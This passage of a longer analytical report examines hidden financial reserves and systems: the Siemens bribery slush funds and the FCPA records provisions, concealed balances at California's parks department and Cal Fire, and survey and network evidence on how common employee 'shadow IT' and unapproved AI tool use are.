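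The best evidence of displacement comes from the second period, when an Austrian prosecutor seized off-book accounts used by Siemens's telecommunications division. The division's accounting department had been writing special cheques to two former managers, who paid them into these accounts in Austria. According to the Justice Department, the division stopped using the cheques between about September 2000 and March 2002, while the prosecutor was seizing the accounts. In September 2000 the division also began having its German bank issue bearer cheques, which anyone holding them can cash, to two former managers who paid them into off-book accounts. Siemens agreed that it set up the new system largely to replace the old one. About $82.4 million moved through the new system between March 2001 and September 2003.

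A similar substitution occurred in Venezuela. A consultant in Dubai had a contract to supply workshop equipment for a metro line, but another company was supplying the equipment. When the consultant's name came up in the Italian bribery investigation, a finance chief was told to end the contract. The SEC alleged that he transferred it to a different consultant in Dubai, and the arrangement continued.

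The effect of the company's own controls is much harder to determine. In August 2004 Siemens restricted the use of bank accounts held by employees or third parties, and payments through slush funds and cash nearly stopped the following month. They had averaged about $8.5 million a month since March 2001. At that rate, about $204 million more would have gone through these routes between October 2004 and mid-November 2006. It is unclear whether that money went instead to consultants and intermediaries, who received $955 million between March 2001 and November 2006.

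The SEC published no yearly totals for consultants, and their $955 million total is consistent with the bribes either moving to them or not. If none moved, consultants could have received a steady $14 million a month throughout. If all moved, they would have received about $11 million a month before October 2004 and $19 million after. The timing shows that people largely gave up a route that the company had restricted, but the published figures are not enough to determine whether the bribes stopped too or moved to consultants.

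Siemens first regulated consultants in June 2005, when it banned success fees and required compliance officers to approve each agreement. According to the Justice Department, some staff then renamed consulting contracts "agency agreements" to avoid detection under the new rules. When headquarters asked regional compliance officers to send in their consulting agreements, most replied that they had none or saw nothing wrong with them. The chief compliance officer told the board that he doubted these replies, but nobody followed up. In the two-channel model, headquarters had a reading close to zero and good reason to doubt it.

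Not everyone looked for another route. A senior manager in the medical division had approved 26 payments to Chinese consultants on behalf of two American subsidiaries, under a scheme that sent approvals through Germany to reduce the risk of prosecution in the United States. He then refused to approve more because he worried about what would happen to his family if he went to prison. The division's finance chief pressured him but didn't change his mind. The SEC judged that the controls of 2004 and 2005 appeared to have been "partially effective", and the file probably can't support a stronger conclusion.

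### The law against false books

The American law that Siemens broke grew out of earlier corporate confessions. After the Watergate investigations uncovered illegal corporate donations to politicians, the SEC encouraged companies to disclose other kinds of questionable payments. A House committee reported in 1977 that more than 400 companies had admitted making such payments and had paid well over $300 million to foreign officials, politicians and parties. Companies had commonly hidden the money through false entries and secret funds, and the SEC asked Congress to act against the concealment as well as the bribes.

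Congress did both in the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977. One part of the Act prohibits bribing foreign officials. The accounting provisions apply to companies with securities registered in the United States, and they impose two duties. A company must keep books and records that reflect its transactions and assets accurately, fairly and in reasonable detail. It must also maintain internal accounting controls that give reasonable assurance of four things:

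- staff carry out transactions only as management has authorised;
- they record transactions well enough for the company to prepare proper accounts and keep track of its assets;
- they have access to assets only with management's authority;
- the company compares its recorded assets with the assets that exist, at reasonable intervals, and acts on any difference.

The last of these makes reconciliation a legal duty. But a company can't reconcile an account that appears on no list, like many of those at Siemens.

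These duties apply whatever the money is for, unlike the United Nations convention's rule on false books. The SEC enforced them against Rollins, Dell and Microsoft in cases that did not involve bribery. The standard of "reasonable detail" also makes it harder for a company to argue that a $50,000 adjustment was too small to matter.

They also made it easier to convict Siemens. The German parent company pleaded guilty to violating the controls and records provisions, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Judgment in a Criminal Case* (2009). Neither charge was for bribery, so prosecutors could convict the parent for the false invoices and missing controls without proving which official had received each payment.

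However, Siemens had been subject to these provisions since March 2001 and kept its slush funds running for years. It had few people to enforce them. In July 2005 its compliance office compared itself with General Electric's, which had 300 "ombudsmen". Siemens had six compliance lawyers for more than 400,000 employees, and they also had to defend the company against the allegations they were supposed to investigate. According to the SEC, managers caught paying bribes in Italy left with full retirement benefits, and one of them also received €1.8 million in severance. An employee weighing the risks would have seen that the expected penalty was low and that the company might even cover it.

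### What changed after the raid

In November 2006, Munich law enforcement raided Siemens' offices and arrested several employees. Siemens began introducing new controls that month and made anti-corruption training mandatory in 2007. It also opened a company-wide internal investigation and offered amnesty to lower-level employees who told it what they knew. When the SEC (2008) announced the settlement, it called both essential to finding out how far the bribery had gone.

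Under the guilty plea, the Justice Department also required accounting controls to keep the books accurate and a senior compliance official who could report directly to a committee of the supervisory board. These requirements addressed an old problem, since managers had repeatedly given the audit committee incomplete or false information. In April 2005, a member asked the chief financial officer whether cash might exist outside the company's accounts. He said there was no indication of any, although he knew there was. The settlement with the SEC also placed Siemens under an independent monitor for four years.

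Siemens paid about $1.6 billion in fines and surrendered profits to the American and German authorities. The article *Anticorruption Compliance Standards in the Aftermath of the Siemens Scandal* puts the total cost at more than €2 billion. The American criminal fine was $450 million, far below the sentencing guidelines' range of $1.35 billion to $2.7 billion. PwC's *FCPA services*, a briefing for companies, quotes the Justice Department as attributing the lower fine partly to the company's "extraordinary rehabilitation".

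Of the $1.4 billion in bribes that the SEC identified, all but $27.5 million came before 15 November 2006. Payments fell by nearly nine-tenths, from about $20 million a month before that date to $2.6 million a month over the following ten and a half months. The new controls can't be credited with the whole drop, because the raid, the arrests, the newspaper coverage and the reforms came almost together, and any of them might have frightened people into stopping. The figures also come largely from the company's own investigation, which, with the help of the amnesty, was probably better at finding old payments than ones that someone was still trying to hide.

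### How the cases came to light

In several of these companies, someone inside knew about the problem long before the authorities acted. Siemens' outside auditors found in 2003 that telecommunications staff had taken €4.12 million in cash to Nigeria. A compliance lawyer spent one day investigating and reported that this was not an isolated case, but the chief financial officer disciplined nobody. In 2004 an employee in Siemens' financial audit department questioned the internal accounts. The SEC alleged that Siemens gradually removed him from his job and gave him "special projects" from home until he left the following year.

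The SEC's inquiry into Microsoft apparently had a similar origin in a lawsuit by Charles Pancerzewski, a former internal auditor, the Associated Press reported in *Microsoft Agrees To Refrain From Accounting Violations in SEC Settlement* (2002). He said Microsoft had wrongly dismissed him for warning that its reserves might break SEC rules, and the company settled the suit. Dell's audit committee ran its own investigation in 2006 and 2007 and found that staff had sometimes given auditors information they knew to be incorrect or incomplete. Dell restated four years of accounts.

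The enforcement files are a biased sample of warnings, so they are weak evidence that hidden reserves usually come out through a disgruntled auditor. When an internal auditor objects and the finance director quietly corrects the reserve, there is no lawsuit and no file. The same bias affects conclusions about controls. The files are full of controls that people got around, because a company whose two-signature rule worked in 2001 had no reason to appear in an SEC complaint in 2008.

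Rollins, by contrast, was the fourth case the SEC attributed to its EPS Initiative, in which staff use data analysis to look for accounting violations that are otherwise hard to detect. A search of published earnings can identify a company that repeatedly reports results just above its forecast, but it is unlikely to find a reserve used to improve one division's results, and it would not find a suitcase of cash. *Earnings Management Keyed to A Poor Control Environment* (2022), published on the website SEC Actions, observed that the agency's efforts against earnings management had produced few cases, and that many of its accounting cases began only after a company had restated its results.

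The files are more reliable on motive, although the people involved had reasons to present themselves well. Reinhard Siekaczek, a former manager in Siemens's telecommunications business, said he oversaw a bribery budget of $40 million to $50 million a year from 2002 to 2006. He told an interviewer that the aim was to keep the business unit alive and protect thousands of jobs (Taipei Times, 2008). This explanation flatters him, but it is consistent with the facts Siemens admitted, including "tremendous pressure" on employees to meet sales goals. Dell's emails are stronger evidence because the senders wrote them at the time and did not expect a regulator to read them.

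The number of cases also depends on what the authorities choose to pursue. In February 2025 President Trump issued Executive Order 14209, which barred the Attorney General from opening new investigations under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act for 180 days, apart from individual exceptions. In June the Justice Department issued new guidelines that allowed cases to resume with narrower priorities. The order was directed at the Justice Department and left the accounting provisions in force, so the SEC could still bring civil cases under them. Foreign bribery cases would probably fall after 2025 even if no company changed how it kept its accounts.

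## Investigations of public departments that hid money

Public departments have budgets that someone else can cut. In the 2000s, two California state departments kept money out of the figures that the state's budget office relied on. The Department of Parks and Recreation left out about $20 million of its own income, much as the water company's laboratory left out most of its private fees. The Department of Forestry and Fire Protection, known as Cal Fire, had a private association hold about $3.7 million and use it to pay for equipment and training.

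### Two balances for one fund

California's State Controller keeps the state's accounts and publishes them every year, and the Department of Finance prepares the governor's budget. Both need to know how much money each state fund contains. The parks department's accounting office reported a balance to the Controller, and its budget office reported one to Finance. State policy required the two balances to match.

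They almost never agreed for the State Parks and Recreation Fund, which takes in about $100 million a year, largely from visitors' fees. The California State Auditor's *Department of Parks and Recreation* (2013) compares the balances over 20 years. Some difference is normal, because the budget counts goods as spent when a department orders them and the Controller counts them when they arrive. The two offices also treated some payroll costs differently. The comparison therefore starts by adjusting the Controller's figure, as in this calculation for June 2011 (in millions of dollars):

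77.9 − 18.6 (goods on order) − 7.2 (deferred payroll) = 52.1

52.1 − 31.7 (balance reported to Finance) = 20.4

| End of June | Controller's balance, adjusted | Balance reported to Finance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 7.7 | 2.2 | 5.5 |
| 1999 | 16.1 | 2.2 | 13.9 |
| 2001 | 41.9 | 19.1 | 22.8 |
| 2003 | 36.0 | 6.8 | 29.2 |
| 2007 | 25.9 | 5.7 | 20.2 |
| 2011 | 52.1 | 31.7 | 20.4 |
| 2012 | 58.2 | 58.2 | 0 |

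At the peak in 2003, Finance knew about less than a fifth of the money.

The gap probably began as a mistake. In *Report of Investigation into Discrepancies in Financial Reports*, Deputy Attorney General Thomas Patton traced it to "prior-year adjustments", a line in the budget statement where staff correct earlier years' figures. From 1995 to 2000 the department ran two budgeting systems side by side, which may have led to errors in that line. Because each year's closing balance is the next year's opening balance, staff could carry an old error forward even while reporting the current year's income and spending correctly, as they apparently did from 2000 onwards.

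The budget officer noticed the gap as early as 1998, and in 2001 she asked the accounting office to help her explain it. Patton took this as strong evidence that nobody had set out to build a secret reserve. That seems right, because anyone who had would be unlikely to ask accountants to investigate it. By the autumn of 2002 an accounting specialist had found the cause of the gap, which stood at $26.8 million. The department could have corrected the balance then, but it reported another wrong one, and by the following June the gap had grown to $29.2 million.

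Patton concluded that the concealment was deliberate by 2003 at the latest, and perhaps as early as 1999. It became deliberate without anyone having to invent a figure. Only the staff's knowledge had changed, as happens when a prudent reserve turns into a cookie-jar reserve.

Witnesses consistently said they kept quiet mainly because they feared that Finance would cut the department's General Fund support again if it saw the extra fee money. The General Fund is the state's main pool of tax revenue, and the department's support from it had already fallen. The witnesses also expected the disclosure to be embarrassing.

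If the department hid the money to prevent cuts, the plan failed at least once. The governor's January 2011 budget proposed cutting the department's General Fund money by $11 million, and in May the department announced that it would have to close up to 70 parks. Finance might have cut more if it had known about the $20 million, or the Legislature might have used the money to keep parks open.

The department apparently never spent the hidden money, which Patton called "an essentially useless reserve". It could spend only what the Legislature had appropriated, and the Legislature had not appropriated a balance that the budget did not show. A former senior manager told the California State Auditor that the department meant to use the cash in years when fees fell short, but to do so it would have had to admit that the cash existed.

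Several employees tried to get the problem fixed. Around 2003, the accounting office began preparing its own statements for the budget office, which went on submitting different numbers. A budget officer who arrived in February 2011 raised the matter with two senior managers, who told her to change nothing. The concealment ended after Aaron Robertson became head of administrative services in January 2012. He reported it up the chain of command and outside the department, which nobody before him had been willing to do.

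It probably helped that Robertson had no earlier reports of his own to defend, but being new was not enough. The budget officer was also new and had less authority. Another head of administrative services learned of the money soon after he arrived in 2003 and accepted his predecessors' decision.

### The other $33.5 million

The parks department also had a gap of $33.5 million in a separate fund for off-highway vehicles, but Patton found no evidence that anyone had intentionally hidden money in that fund. Journalists often added this gap to the $20.4 million and wrote that the department had hidden $54 million.

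The gap in the vehicle fund did not look like a hidden surplus, because a department trying to look poor would not have reported more money to Finance than to the Controller. This department reported $35.1 million more to Finance in 2006 and $20.6 million more in June 2010.

Finance itself caused much of the gap in 2011. A change in the law had accidentally sent too much fuel tax to the vehicle fund, and the department correctly told both offices that it had received $117.5 million in transfers. Finance then lowered the figure in the governor's budget to $62.6 million because it expected a law correcting the error, which did not pass until June 2012. Without that reduction, the balance in the budget would have been more than $20 million too high.

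In December 2012, Finance's auditors nevertheless attributed all the differences in both funds over 19 years to intentional under-reporting. Patton rejected this as too broad. The Los Angeles Times' *Parks agency had money problems years before scandal, audit finds* reported a total surplus of $54 million, but said the Attorney General's office had found that only $20.4 million of it was deliberately hidden.

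Finance also compared balances in more than 500 other special funds after the scandal broke. According to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 1487* (2012), the differences came to $1.7 billion in one direction and $2.1 billion in the other. Accounting methods and timing caused about 80% of them. A large gap between two official balances is therefore worth investigating, but an unexplained gap is poor evidence of concealment.

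### An account in someone else's name

Cal Fire bills people and companies that negligently start wildfires for the cost of putting them out. In May 2005 a senior manager in its law enforcement unit signed an agreement with the California District Attorneys Association, a nonprofit for prosecutors. The association agreed to hold part of the settlement money in a bank account under its own name and tax number, and to spend it as Cal Fire directed.

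The California State Auditor's *Accounts Outside the State's Centralized Treasury System* (2013) found that Cal Fire had put $3.7 million into an account outside the state treasury by September 2012. No law authorized the account, and the Department of Finance had never approved it. In a January 2005 email, a Cal Fire manager explained that he wanted an outside organization to receive the money because, if the state received it, there would be limits on how, when and where his unit could use it, including purchasing rules and spending freezes.

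The association charged 3% on money coming in and 15%, later 5%, on money going out. Its fees came to $373,624, about a tenth of the deposits. Cal Fire's managers paid these fees with public money. Like the laboratory in the two-channel model, they accepted an extra cost to avoid the official channel.

Between 2005 and 2012, Cal Fire approved $1.7 million of equipment purchases from the fund. The fund also paid for training and meetings, including $33,000 for one conference, according to CPA Practice Advisor (2013). Most of the available evidence suggests the purchases were for fire investigations. The auditors checked $641,000 of the purchases and found that the association had recorded them correctly.

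Cal Fire's own records were much worse. The association had bought 527 cameras and 88 hard drives, but Cal Fire's offices reported having only 480 cameras and 62 drives. Staff gave the auditors three equipment lists, all incomplete. One regional official had not tagged the equipment as state property because he had heard that the association owned it, but the association said it did not.

A $13,470 settlement cheque also went missing. A bank processed it in December 2005, but the money never reached the fund, and nobody at Cal Fire asked about it until August 2011. By 2013 the bank no longer had records showing who had cashed it.

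### Warnings and the department's defence

Cal Fire's internal auditors began examining the fund in 2008. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fire agency hid $3.6 million from state*, they wrote in early drafts that the fund needed Finance's approval. The drafts also recorded the chief counsel's concern that Finance would demand that the money go into the state treasury if it learned of the fund. In September 2009 the head of the audit office warned that Cal Fire could be accused of using the fund to bypass state rules on contracts, purchasing and travel.

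The final audit left out some of the most critical comments. A spokeswoman said the auditors had wrongly treated the money as part of the General Fund, because different rules applied to money held by a nonprofit. But the California State Auditor concluded that it was state money, because Cal Fire collected the cheques, delivered them to the association and decided how to spend the money.

The warnings may have made managers more careful about appearances. In August 2010 one manager recommended inviting outside officials to a meeting the fund was paying for, even if only for a few hours. She wrote that this would keep it from looking like solely a Cal Fire project and would help in future audits.

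Cal Fire's director, Ken Pimlott, defended the fund in a message to staff in early 2013. He called it "an invaluable tool" and said the department had never tried to hide it, according to Yamamura's *California fire chief defends secret fund*. Pimlott had taken over in 2010, and said he learned that Finance had not approved the fund only when a reporter asked about it. In Firehouse's *Hidden Calif. Fire Account Surprises Lawmakers*, he said he'd had no way of knowing whether Finance knew.

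He was partly right about disclosure. State lawyers knew money was going to the association because they wrote the payment instructions into settlements. Cal Fire had also named the fund as a potential risk in a 2009 report on its internal controls, though it mentioned only weaknesses in the agreement, not the doubt about whether this was state money. But Finance and the Legislature, which decide how departments may spend, did not know about the fund.

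At least some of the fund's money would otherwise have gone to the General Fund, although another manager argued that the fund helped in negotiations and brought in money that the General Fund would never have received. In two of the eight settlements that the auditors examined, Cal Fire demanded a payment to the fund in its first bill, before there was anything to negotiate. Two case managers and a regional official also said they set the fund's share only after agreeing the total.

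The prosecutors' association helped end the arrangement. Its new accounting firm asked questions, and the association no longer wanted the account under its tax number. Pimlott froze the fund in August 2012, and in April 2013 Cal Fire moved the remaining $813,607 into the state treasury, where the department needed permission to spend the money.

### One reserve was useless and the other was not

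The parks department's hidden money stayed in the state treasury, and the department could not spend it without the Legislature's help. The money was also easy to find, because the Controller's website showed the correct balance throughout. Hiding it could benefit the department only by making the department look poorer. Some hidden surpluses are more useful, such as the old money in US federal agencies' "M accounts", which the agencies could draw on until Congress closed the accounts.

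Cal Fire's money was useful because it was outside the state treasury. A committee of the department's managers could approve a purchase without waiting for an appropriation, and the association would pay. Holding the money outside the treasury also kept the balance off state ledgers. The fund fits the definition of a slush fund, even though most of its known purchases were for the department's work.

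After the parks scandal in 2012, Finance searched for other hidden money by comparing two sets of state records. This method could expose another case like the parks fund, but it missed the Cal Fire account because that account was in neither set.

### What the investigators could not settle

Patton's account of the parks case depends heavily on interviews with 40 current and former employees, many of whom had reasons to shift the blame. Two former colleagues said that the financial services manager knew about the gap by 2003, which he denied. Patton did not believe him, but could not establish whether the manager had made the first decision alone or told his superiors, who also denied knowing.

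The evidence about the department's director is weaker still. One report that she knew turned out to be speculation, and two witnesses thought they had explained the balances to her but weren't sure she had understood. She declined a recorded interview. Finance's audit appears to have blamed a different official, although he joined the department two years after the misreporting had become deliberate.

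The working papers behind the old budget statements are probably gone, so nobody can now recalculate the original error. The argument that it began innocently rests on how staff behaved when they noticed the gap. Cal Fire's emails, like Dell's, are better evidence of motive than later interviews. They are also harder to dismiss as the work of the department's opponents, some of whom were fighting it in court at the time.

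Neither case is much evidence of how common such money is. An unusually determined manager brought one to light, and a newspaper revealed the other. The California State Auditor tested 11 of the nearly 1,400 accounts outside the treasury and found serious control problems only in Cal Fire's. But the auditors chose the 11 by judgement, so we can't infer that one in eleven of all such accounts has these problems.

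### Reconciliation after 2012

Years before the scandal, Finance was already comparing balances and sending the parks department lists of differences. It sent lists in 1998, 1999, 2002 and 2003, but the department failed to resolve the differences, and no one made it explain them. The lists then stopped. In a 2006 email, Finance blamed the Controller's office for not supplying the necessary file. An official in the Controller's office told the California State Auditor that the balances were in its published reports, and that even when Finance had received current figures, nobody had investigated or corrected the differences.

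In August 2012 the two offices agreed that the Controller would again supply balances, with preliminary figures in October and final ones in March. The next month, the California Legislature's *AB 1487* (2012) required the Controller's annual report to use the same accounting basis as the budget. It also required Finance to set up procedures for annually reconciling the balances that each department gives to the two offices.

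These duties are still in force. The California Department of Finance's *Fund Balance Reconciliation* set deadlines of 28 September and 5 October 2026 for departments to submit their latest reconciliations. The department's *BL 25-07*, a letter of instructions for the 2026–27 budget, also requires each department's director, or someone one level below, to sign a certificate for each fund. A Finance spokesman said in 2013 that department heads who vouched for false figures risked perjury charges. This makes it harder for directors to leave the matter to subordinates and later say they weren't told.

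The California State Controller's Office compares fund balances in its own figures with those in the governor's budget and publishes the results. A fund fails if its two balances differ by more than $100,000 and by more than 3%. The parks fund's gap in 2011 was 64% of the balance in the budget, so it would have failed. The office's *2022-23 Financial Reporting Checklist* lists one fund with $10.9 million in the Controller's figures and $4.8 million in the governor's budget. In the *2024-25 Financial Reporting Checklist*, the same fund's balances were within about 2% of each other, and 29 of the first 30 funds listed passed.

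Large gaps still occur, but they are now visible and can close within two years, whereas the parks department's lasted well over a decade. Some differences are unavoidable because the Controller's final balances are not ready when Finance prepares the budget.

The parks department was slower to change its own management. As of October 2014, it had held none of that year's planned executive meetings to monitor the budget, according to the California State Auditor's *Report 2012-121.1 Recommendations and Responses in 2014-041*. It had also set the threshold for telling its director about Finance's changes to a fund balance at 40% of the department's total budget authority. On its 2012–13 budget of nearly $574 million, that would be about $230 million, more than four times the change that had caused the confusion over the vehicle fund. By August 2013, Finance had already adopted a policy of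 disclosing such changes and reconciling them with the Controller's figures.

Cal Fire carried out nearly all the recommendations addressed to it, according to the California State Auditor's *Report 2013-107 Recommendations*. It separated the job of pursuing settlements from the job of receiving the money, and had staff outside the programme compare expected payments with deposits. It also counted and tagged the fund's equipment in October 2013.

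The Controller and the State Treasurer now keep separate lists of accounts outside the treasury and compare them every year. The comparison should expose an account that a department reports to only one of them. It probably would not have exposed Cal Fire's account, which was in another organization's name and held money that Cal Fire did not regard as the state's.

Checking where settlement money goes is more promising, because the settlement records the agreed amount and who receives it. Since May 2013, the Attorney General's office has required a department's chief lawyer to confirm that the department has authority to direct a payment outside the state treasury. The State Auditor also asked the Legislature to require departments to deposit all settlement money in the treasury, but the Legislature has only partly done so.

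## Surveys, interviews and technical counts of shadow IT

California's auditors could compare two official balances for the same fund, but a private cloud account usually has no official record. To find out how common such accounts are, researchers have to ask people about them or inspect networks and computers.

Shadow IT often starts small. The water company's analyst might pay for her cloud account with her own card, or with a company card whose statement shows only a minor subscription. A colleague keeps test results in a spreadsheet and adds formulas that flag unsafe readings. Two years later, the laboratory can't produce its weekly report without it. The IT department's list includes the spreadsheet program but not the system he built in it. The sampling crews plan their rounds in a private messaging group on their own phones.

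AI has added more forms of shadow IT. Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026), in *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, interviewed leaders at 27 Australian companies and public bodies that run communications, energy and water services. Interviewees described staff pasting documents into public chatbots and suppliers switching on AI features in software the organization already used. At one organization, employees had built their own AI tools for searching documents, and IT found out only when the employees wanted to share them. An AI agent can go further than a chatbot by installing software and writing programs with the access rights of the employee who started it.

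### Why employees go around the IT department

Klotz and colleagues reviewed 107 publications from 2000 to August 2018 and sorted the causes of shadow IT into three groups. *Enablers* make it possible, such as simple cloud services and staff who know how to use them. *Motivators* give people a reason, such as an official system that lacks a function, a long wait for the IT department, or colleagues who already use something else. *Missing barriers* are restrictions that don't exist or that nobody knows about.

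The two most common motivators were shortcomings in the official systems and an IT department that doesn't understand what the business unit needs, each appearing in 41% of the publications. Slow IT departments appeared in 21%, and a lack of restrictions in 12%. These figures count how often researchers wrote about each motivator, so they can't show that poor systems cause more shadow IT than slow IT departments do. Most of the publications were qualitative and only five used experiments, so they are useful for identifying motives but poor evidence of which matter most.

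Some motives for shadow IT are less sympathetic than needing a function the official systems lack. Staff may continue a project in secret because they failed to finish it on time, or build their own system to regain control they lost to a new central one.

Some evidence also contradicts the idea that people leave official systems because those systems are bad. Klotz and colleagues cite an experiment by Haag and co-authors in which people who used a shadow system found the mandatory system just as useful as people who did not. Dittes and co-authors, also cited in the review, found that 80% of employees who broke IT standards didn't know they were breaking them. The two-channel model does not describe these employees well, because they could not weigh the penalty for a violation they were unaware of.

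Teachers give similar reasons for using unapproved apps. Kelso, Soshitaishvili and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Security & Privacy Risks from Unsanctioned Technology Use by Educators*, surveyed 432 American educators in November and December 2024, all of whom had used apps their institutions had not approved. Of these, 387 cited ease of use as a reason and 212 cited price, but only seven mentioned security. About 30% of the schoolteachers and 25% of those in higher education knew that their institution had a policy on such apps. In a companion survey, seven of 29 administrators had themselves recommended unapproved apps to teachers.

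*It's not approved, but many, like myself, ignore the rule* (2025) later cut the sample to 375. The share using personal devices for teaching fell from 87% to 83%, but the policy-awareness percentages stayed the same to the decimal place, so they probably still come from the larger sample.

### The same system, hidden or open

If the laboratory tells the IT department about the spreadsheet and they agree on who will maintain it, the spreadsheet becomes business-managed IT, even if its formulas stay the same.

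Klotz and colleagues treat a shadow system as business-managed as soon as someone identifies it, but a system can be identified without being approved. For example, the IT department might find an analyst's cloud account and object to it. The organization then has to decide how to govern the system, and its choices range from shutting it down to sharing responsibility for it.

Nugraha, Munir and Dirgantari (2025), in *Shadow IT Transformation in the Post-Pandemic Digital Workplace*, report that shadow IT rose from 30–40% before the pandemic to 41% in 2022 and could reach 75% by 2027. But the first figure is a share of IT spending and the other two are shares of employees, so the three don't form a trend. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, trace the 41% and 75% to a prediction by the research firm Gartner about employees who acquire, modify or create technology that the IT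 department can't see. The spending figure has another problem, because money that a department spends on its own technology isn't necessarily hidden.

### What people report

Estimates of how common shadow AI is range from under half to nearly everyone, largely because they measure different things. Canale and Soulis collect several of these estimates, and Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reports the latest result from IBM's annual study of organizations that have had data breaches.

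| Sample | Date | What it measures | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31,000 people, surveyed by Microsoft and LinkedIn | 2024 | AI users who bring their own AI tools to work | 78% | Canale and Soulis |
| 48,000 people worldwide | 2025 | Employees who admit using AI against their employer's policies | 44% | Canale and Soulis |
| The same 48,000 | 2025 | Employees who have avoided revealing their use of AI | 61% | Canale and Soulis |
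| 27 Australian infrastructure organizations | December 2025 to April 2026 | Organizations whose leaders report shadow AI | 26 of 27 | Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues |
| 602 organizations that had a data breach | March 2025 to February 2026 | Security incidents that involved shadow AI | 43% | Cybersecurity Dive |

The 44% is the most direct measure of rule-breaking, but it can include only people who know the rule and will admit to breaking it. The 61% measures hidden use of AI, which is not always shadow AI. For example, an employee might use the company's approved chatbot and let her manager think she wrote a report unaided. In the same survey, 58% of employees regularly used AI for work. Free public tools were more common (70%) than tools from the employer (42%), and some people must have used both, since these figures add up to more than 100%.

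The Microsoft and LinkedIn figure applies only to people who use AI at work. They made up 75% of knowledge workers, so if both percentages describe the same group, about 59% of all knowledge workers brought their own tools. Some may have had permission to use them. Microsoft sells approved AI tools to employers, so it benefits when employers worry about unapproved ones.

Older surveys of ordinary software also found high figures. Klotz and colleagues cite one by Kopper in which 80% of employees used software that the IT department had not approved. A definition that broad could cover many harmless programs.

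The Australian result makes shadow AI sound more common than it is, because one employee using an unapproved chatbot is enough to put an organization among the 26. One interviewee guessed that 80% or 90% of people at their organization used shadow AI. The only organization that reported none had blocked unapproved tools early. It may have none, or its staff may be using these tools on their phones.

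The 43% is more than double the 20% in IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), which covered 600 organizations that had breaches between March 2024 and February 2025. Another 69% of those organizations reported no shadow AI incident, and 11% were unsure. Few were in a good position to know, because only 37% had policies for managing AI or detecting shadow AI, and 34% of that group regularly audited for unapproved AI, or about 13% of the whole sample.

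The increase in 2026 could therefore mean that employees used more shadow AI, that organizations got better at finding it, or both. IBM studies a different group of organizations each year and says its sampling is not scientific enough to support margins of error. Every organization in the study had suffered a breach, so the figure can't be applied to organizations in general.

The survey of educators can't measure prevalence, because the researchers recruited only people who used unapproved apps. It is more useful for showing how shadow IT spreads without anyone choosing it. Of the 432 educators in the first version, 277 had downloaded institutional documents, such as grade books, to personal devices, and 137 of those 277 had devices that automatically backed up to a personal cloud account. A teacher who only wanted to grade at home may therefore have put student records in an account her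 school doesn't know about.

### What networks and computers show

Technical counts avoid some of these problems because network logs don't depend on an employee's memory or honesty. At one of the Australian organizations, software that checks for sensitive data leaving the network raised more than 1,300 alerts in a month. That count doesn't show how many employees were involved, since one employee who uploads fifty documents can set off fifty alerts.

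Counts of installed software come closer to measuring how many people use a tool. Canale and Soulis cite a security vendor's study of nearly 10,000 software developers' environments. It found that 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server (a small program that connects an AI tool to files or other services) and 43% ran two or more AI coding programs. The vendor also reported that security teams could see only about a third of the AI in use at their organizations.

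The vendor sells a product that finds the other two-thirds, and its customers probably bought it because they suspected a problem. Its figures are also for developers, who use more AI tools than most employees. Some of the programs it counted may have been approved or never used.

Even an accurate log and an honest survey can disagree. Suppose 60 of 100 employees use an unapproved chatbot for work:

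- Of these, 25 use it only on their own phones, so the company's network log picks up 35. It also picks up ten other employees who use the chatbot only for private matters at lunch, which makes 45.
- In a questionnaire, 20 of the 60 say no because they think the chatbot is allowed, and another 15 don't want to admit it. The survey therefore finds 25.

Someone who knew only these two results might conclude that the survey had missed 20 people, when it had missed 35. Comparing the names on both lists would separate the lunchtime users from the people who kept quiet. But a survey usually has to be anonymous to get honest answers, so there are no names to compare.

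Agents are harder to count than chatbots. Canale and Soulis explain that a network monitor detects only an encrypted connection, often through a delivery service that unrelated websites share. It can't identify which program on the laptop opened the connection, and it detects nothing if the AI model runs on the laptop itself. Inspecting the laptop helps, but in tests their own detector found an intermittently running agent in only about one scan in three.

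This makes it hard to interpret another Australian finding, that none of the leaders interviewed reported any shadow agents. They worked in tightly regulated industries, where staff may well be more cautious than the developers in the vendor's study. But they were also senior, and chief information officers, at least, tend to underestimate shadow IT. The interviews are good evidence that the leaders had not noticed any shadow agents by April 2026, but weaker evidence that there were none.

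### Does shadow AI make breaches more expensive?

IBM's 2025 study is the usual source for the claim that shadow AI adds $670,000 to the cost of a breach. That figure is the difference between the average cost of a breach at organizations with a high level of shadow AI ($4.74 million) and at those with little or none ($4.07 million). Breaches that involved a shadow AI incident cost an average of $4.63 million, only about $190,000 more than the average for all breaches.

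Neither figure shows what would happen to costs if a company eliminated its shadow AI. Companies with a lot of it may be larger, hold more customer data or have generally weaker security, and any of these could make a breach more expensive. Shadow AI incidents exposed customers' personal information in 65% of cases, compared with 53% for all breaches. This might be because employees fed customer data into chatbots, or because those companies held more of it.

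IBM also estimated how 30 factors were related to costs. Shadow AI was associated with an extra $200,321, and the adoption of AI tools in general with an extra $193,511. If secrecy were what made shadow AI expensive, the difference between the two would probably be bigger.

The gap was wider in the 2026 edition. Incidents involving shadow AI cost an average of $5.39 million, according to Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) puts the average for all breaches at $4.99 million, a difference of about $400,000. Without margins of error, we can't tell whether the gap really doubled. IBM sells security software, so it has an interest in the answer.

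### When hidden work helps

People who use shadow IT usually think it helps them, and sometimes it does. A third of the publications in the review by Klotz and colleagues mention productivity gains, and a quarter mention innovation. At one company, employees secretly built a web platform that sales staff and engineers used for construction drawings, order scheduling and calculations. However, the review found that the expected financial benefits appeared in only a few cases. Hidden systems also tend to depend on the one or two people who built them, and often nobody has documented how they work.

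Success stories about shadow IT are a biased sample. The Australian employees who built their own search tools revealed them when they wanted colleagues to use them. Someone whose tool didn't work would have had no reason to mention it. Security teams have the opposite bias, since they usually learn of a hidden tool because it has leaked something. A manager who hears mostly from inventors and a security chief who hears mostly about leaks could disagree completely about the same company, each citing real cases.

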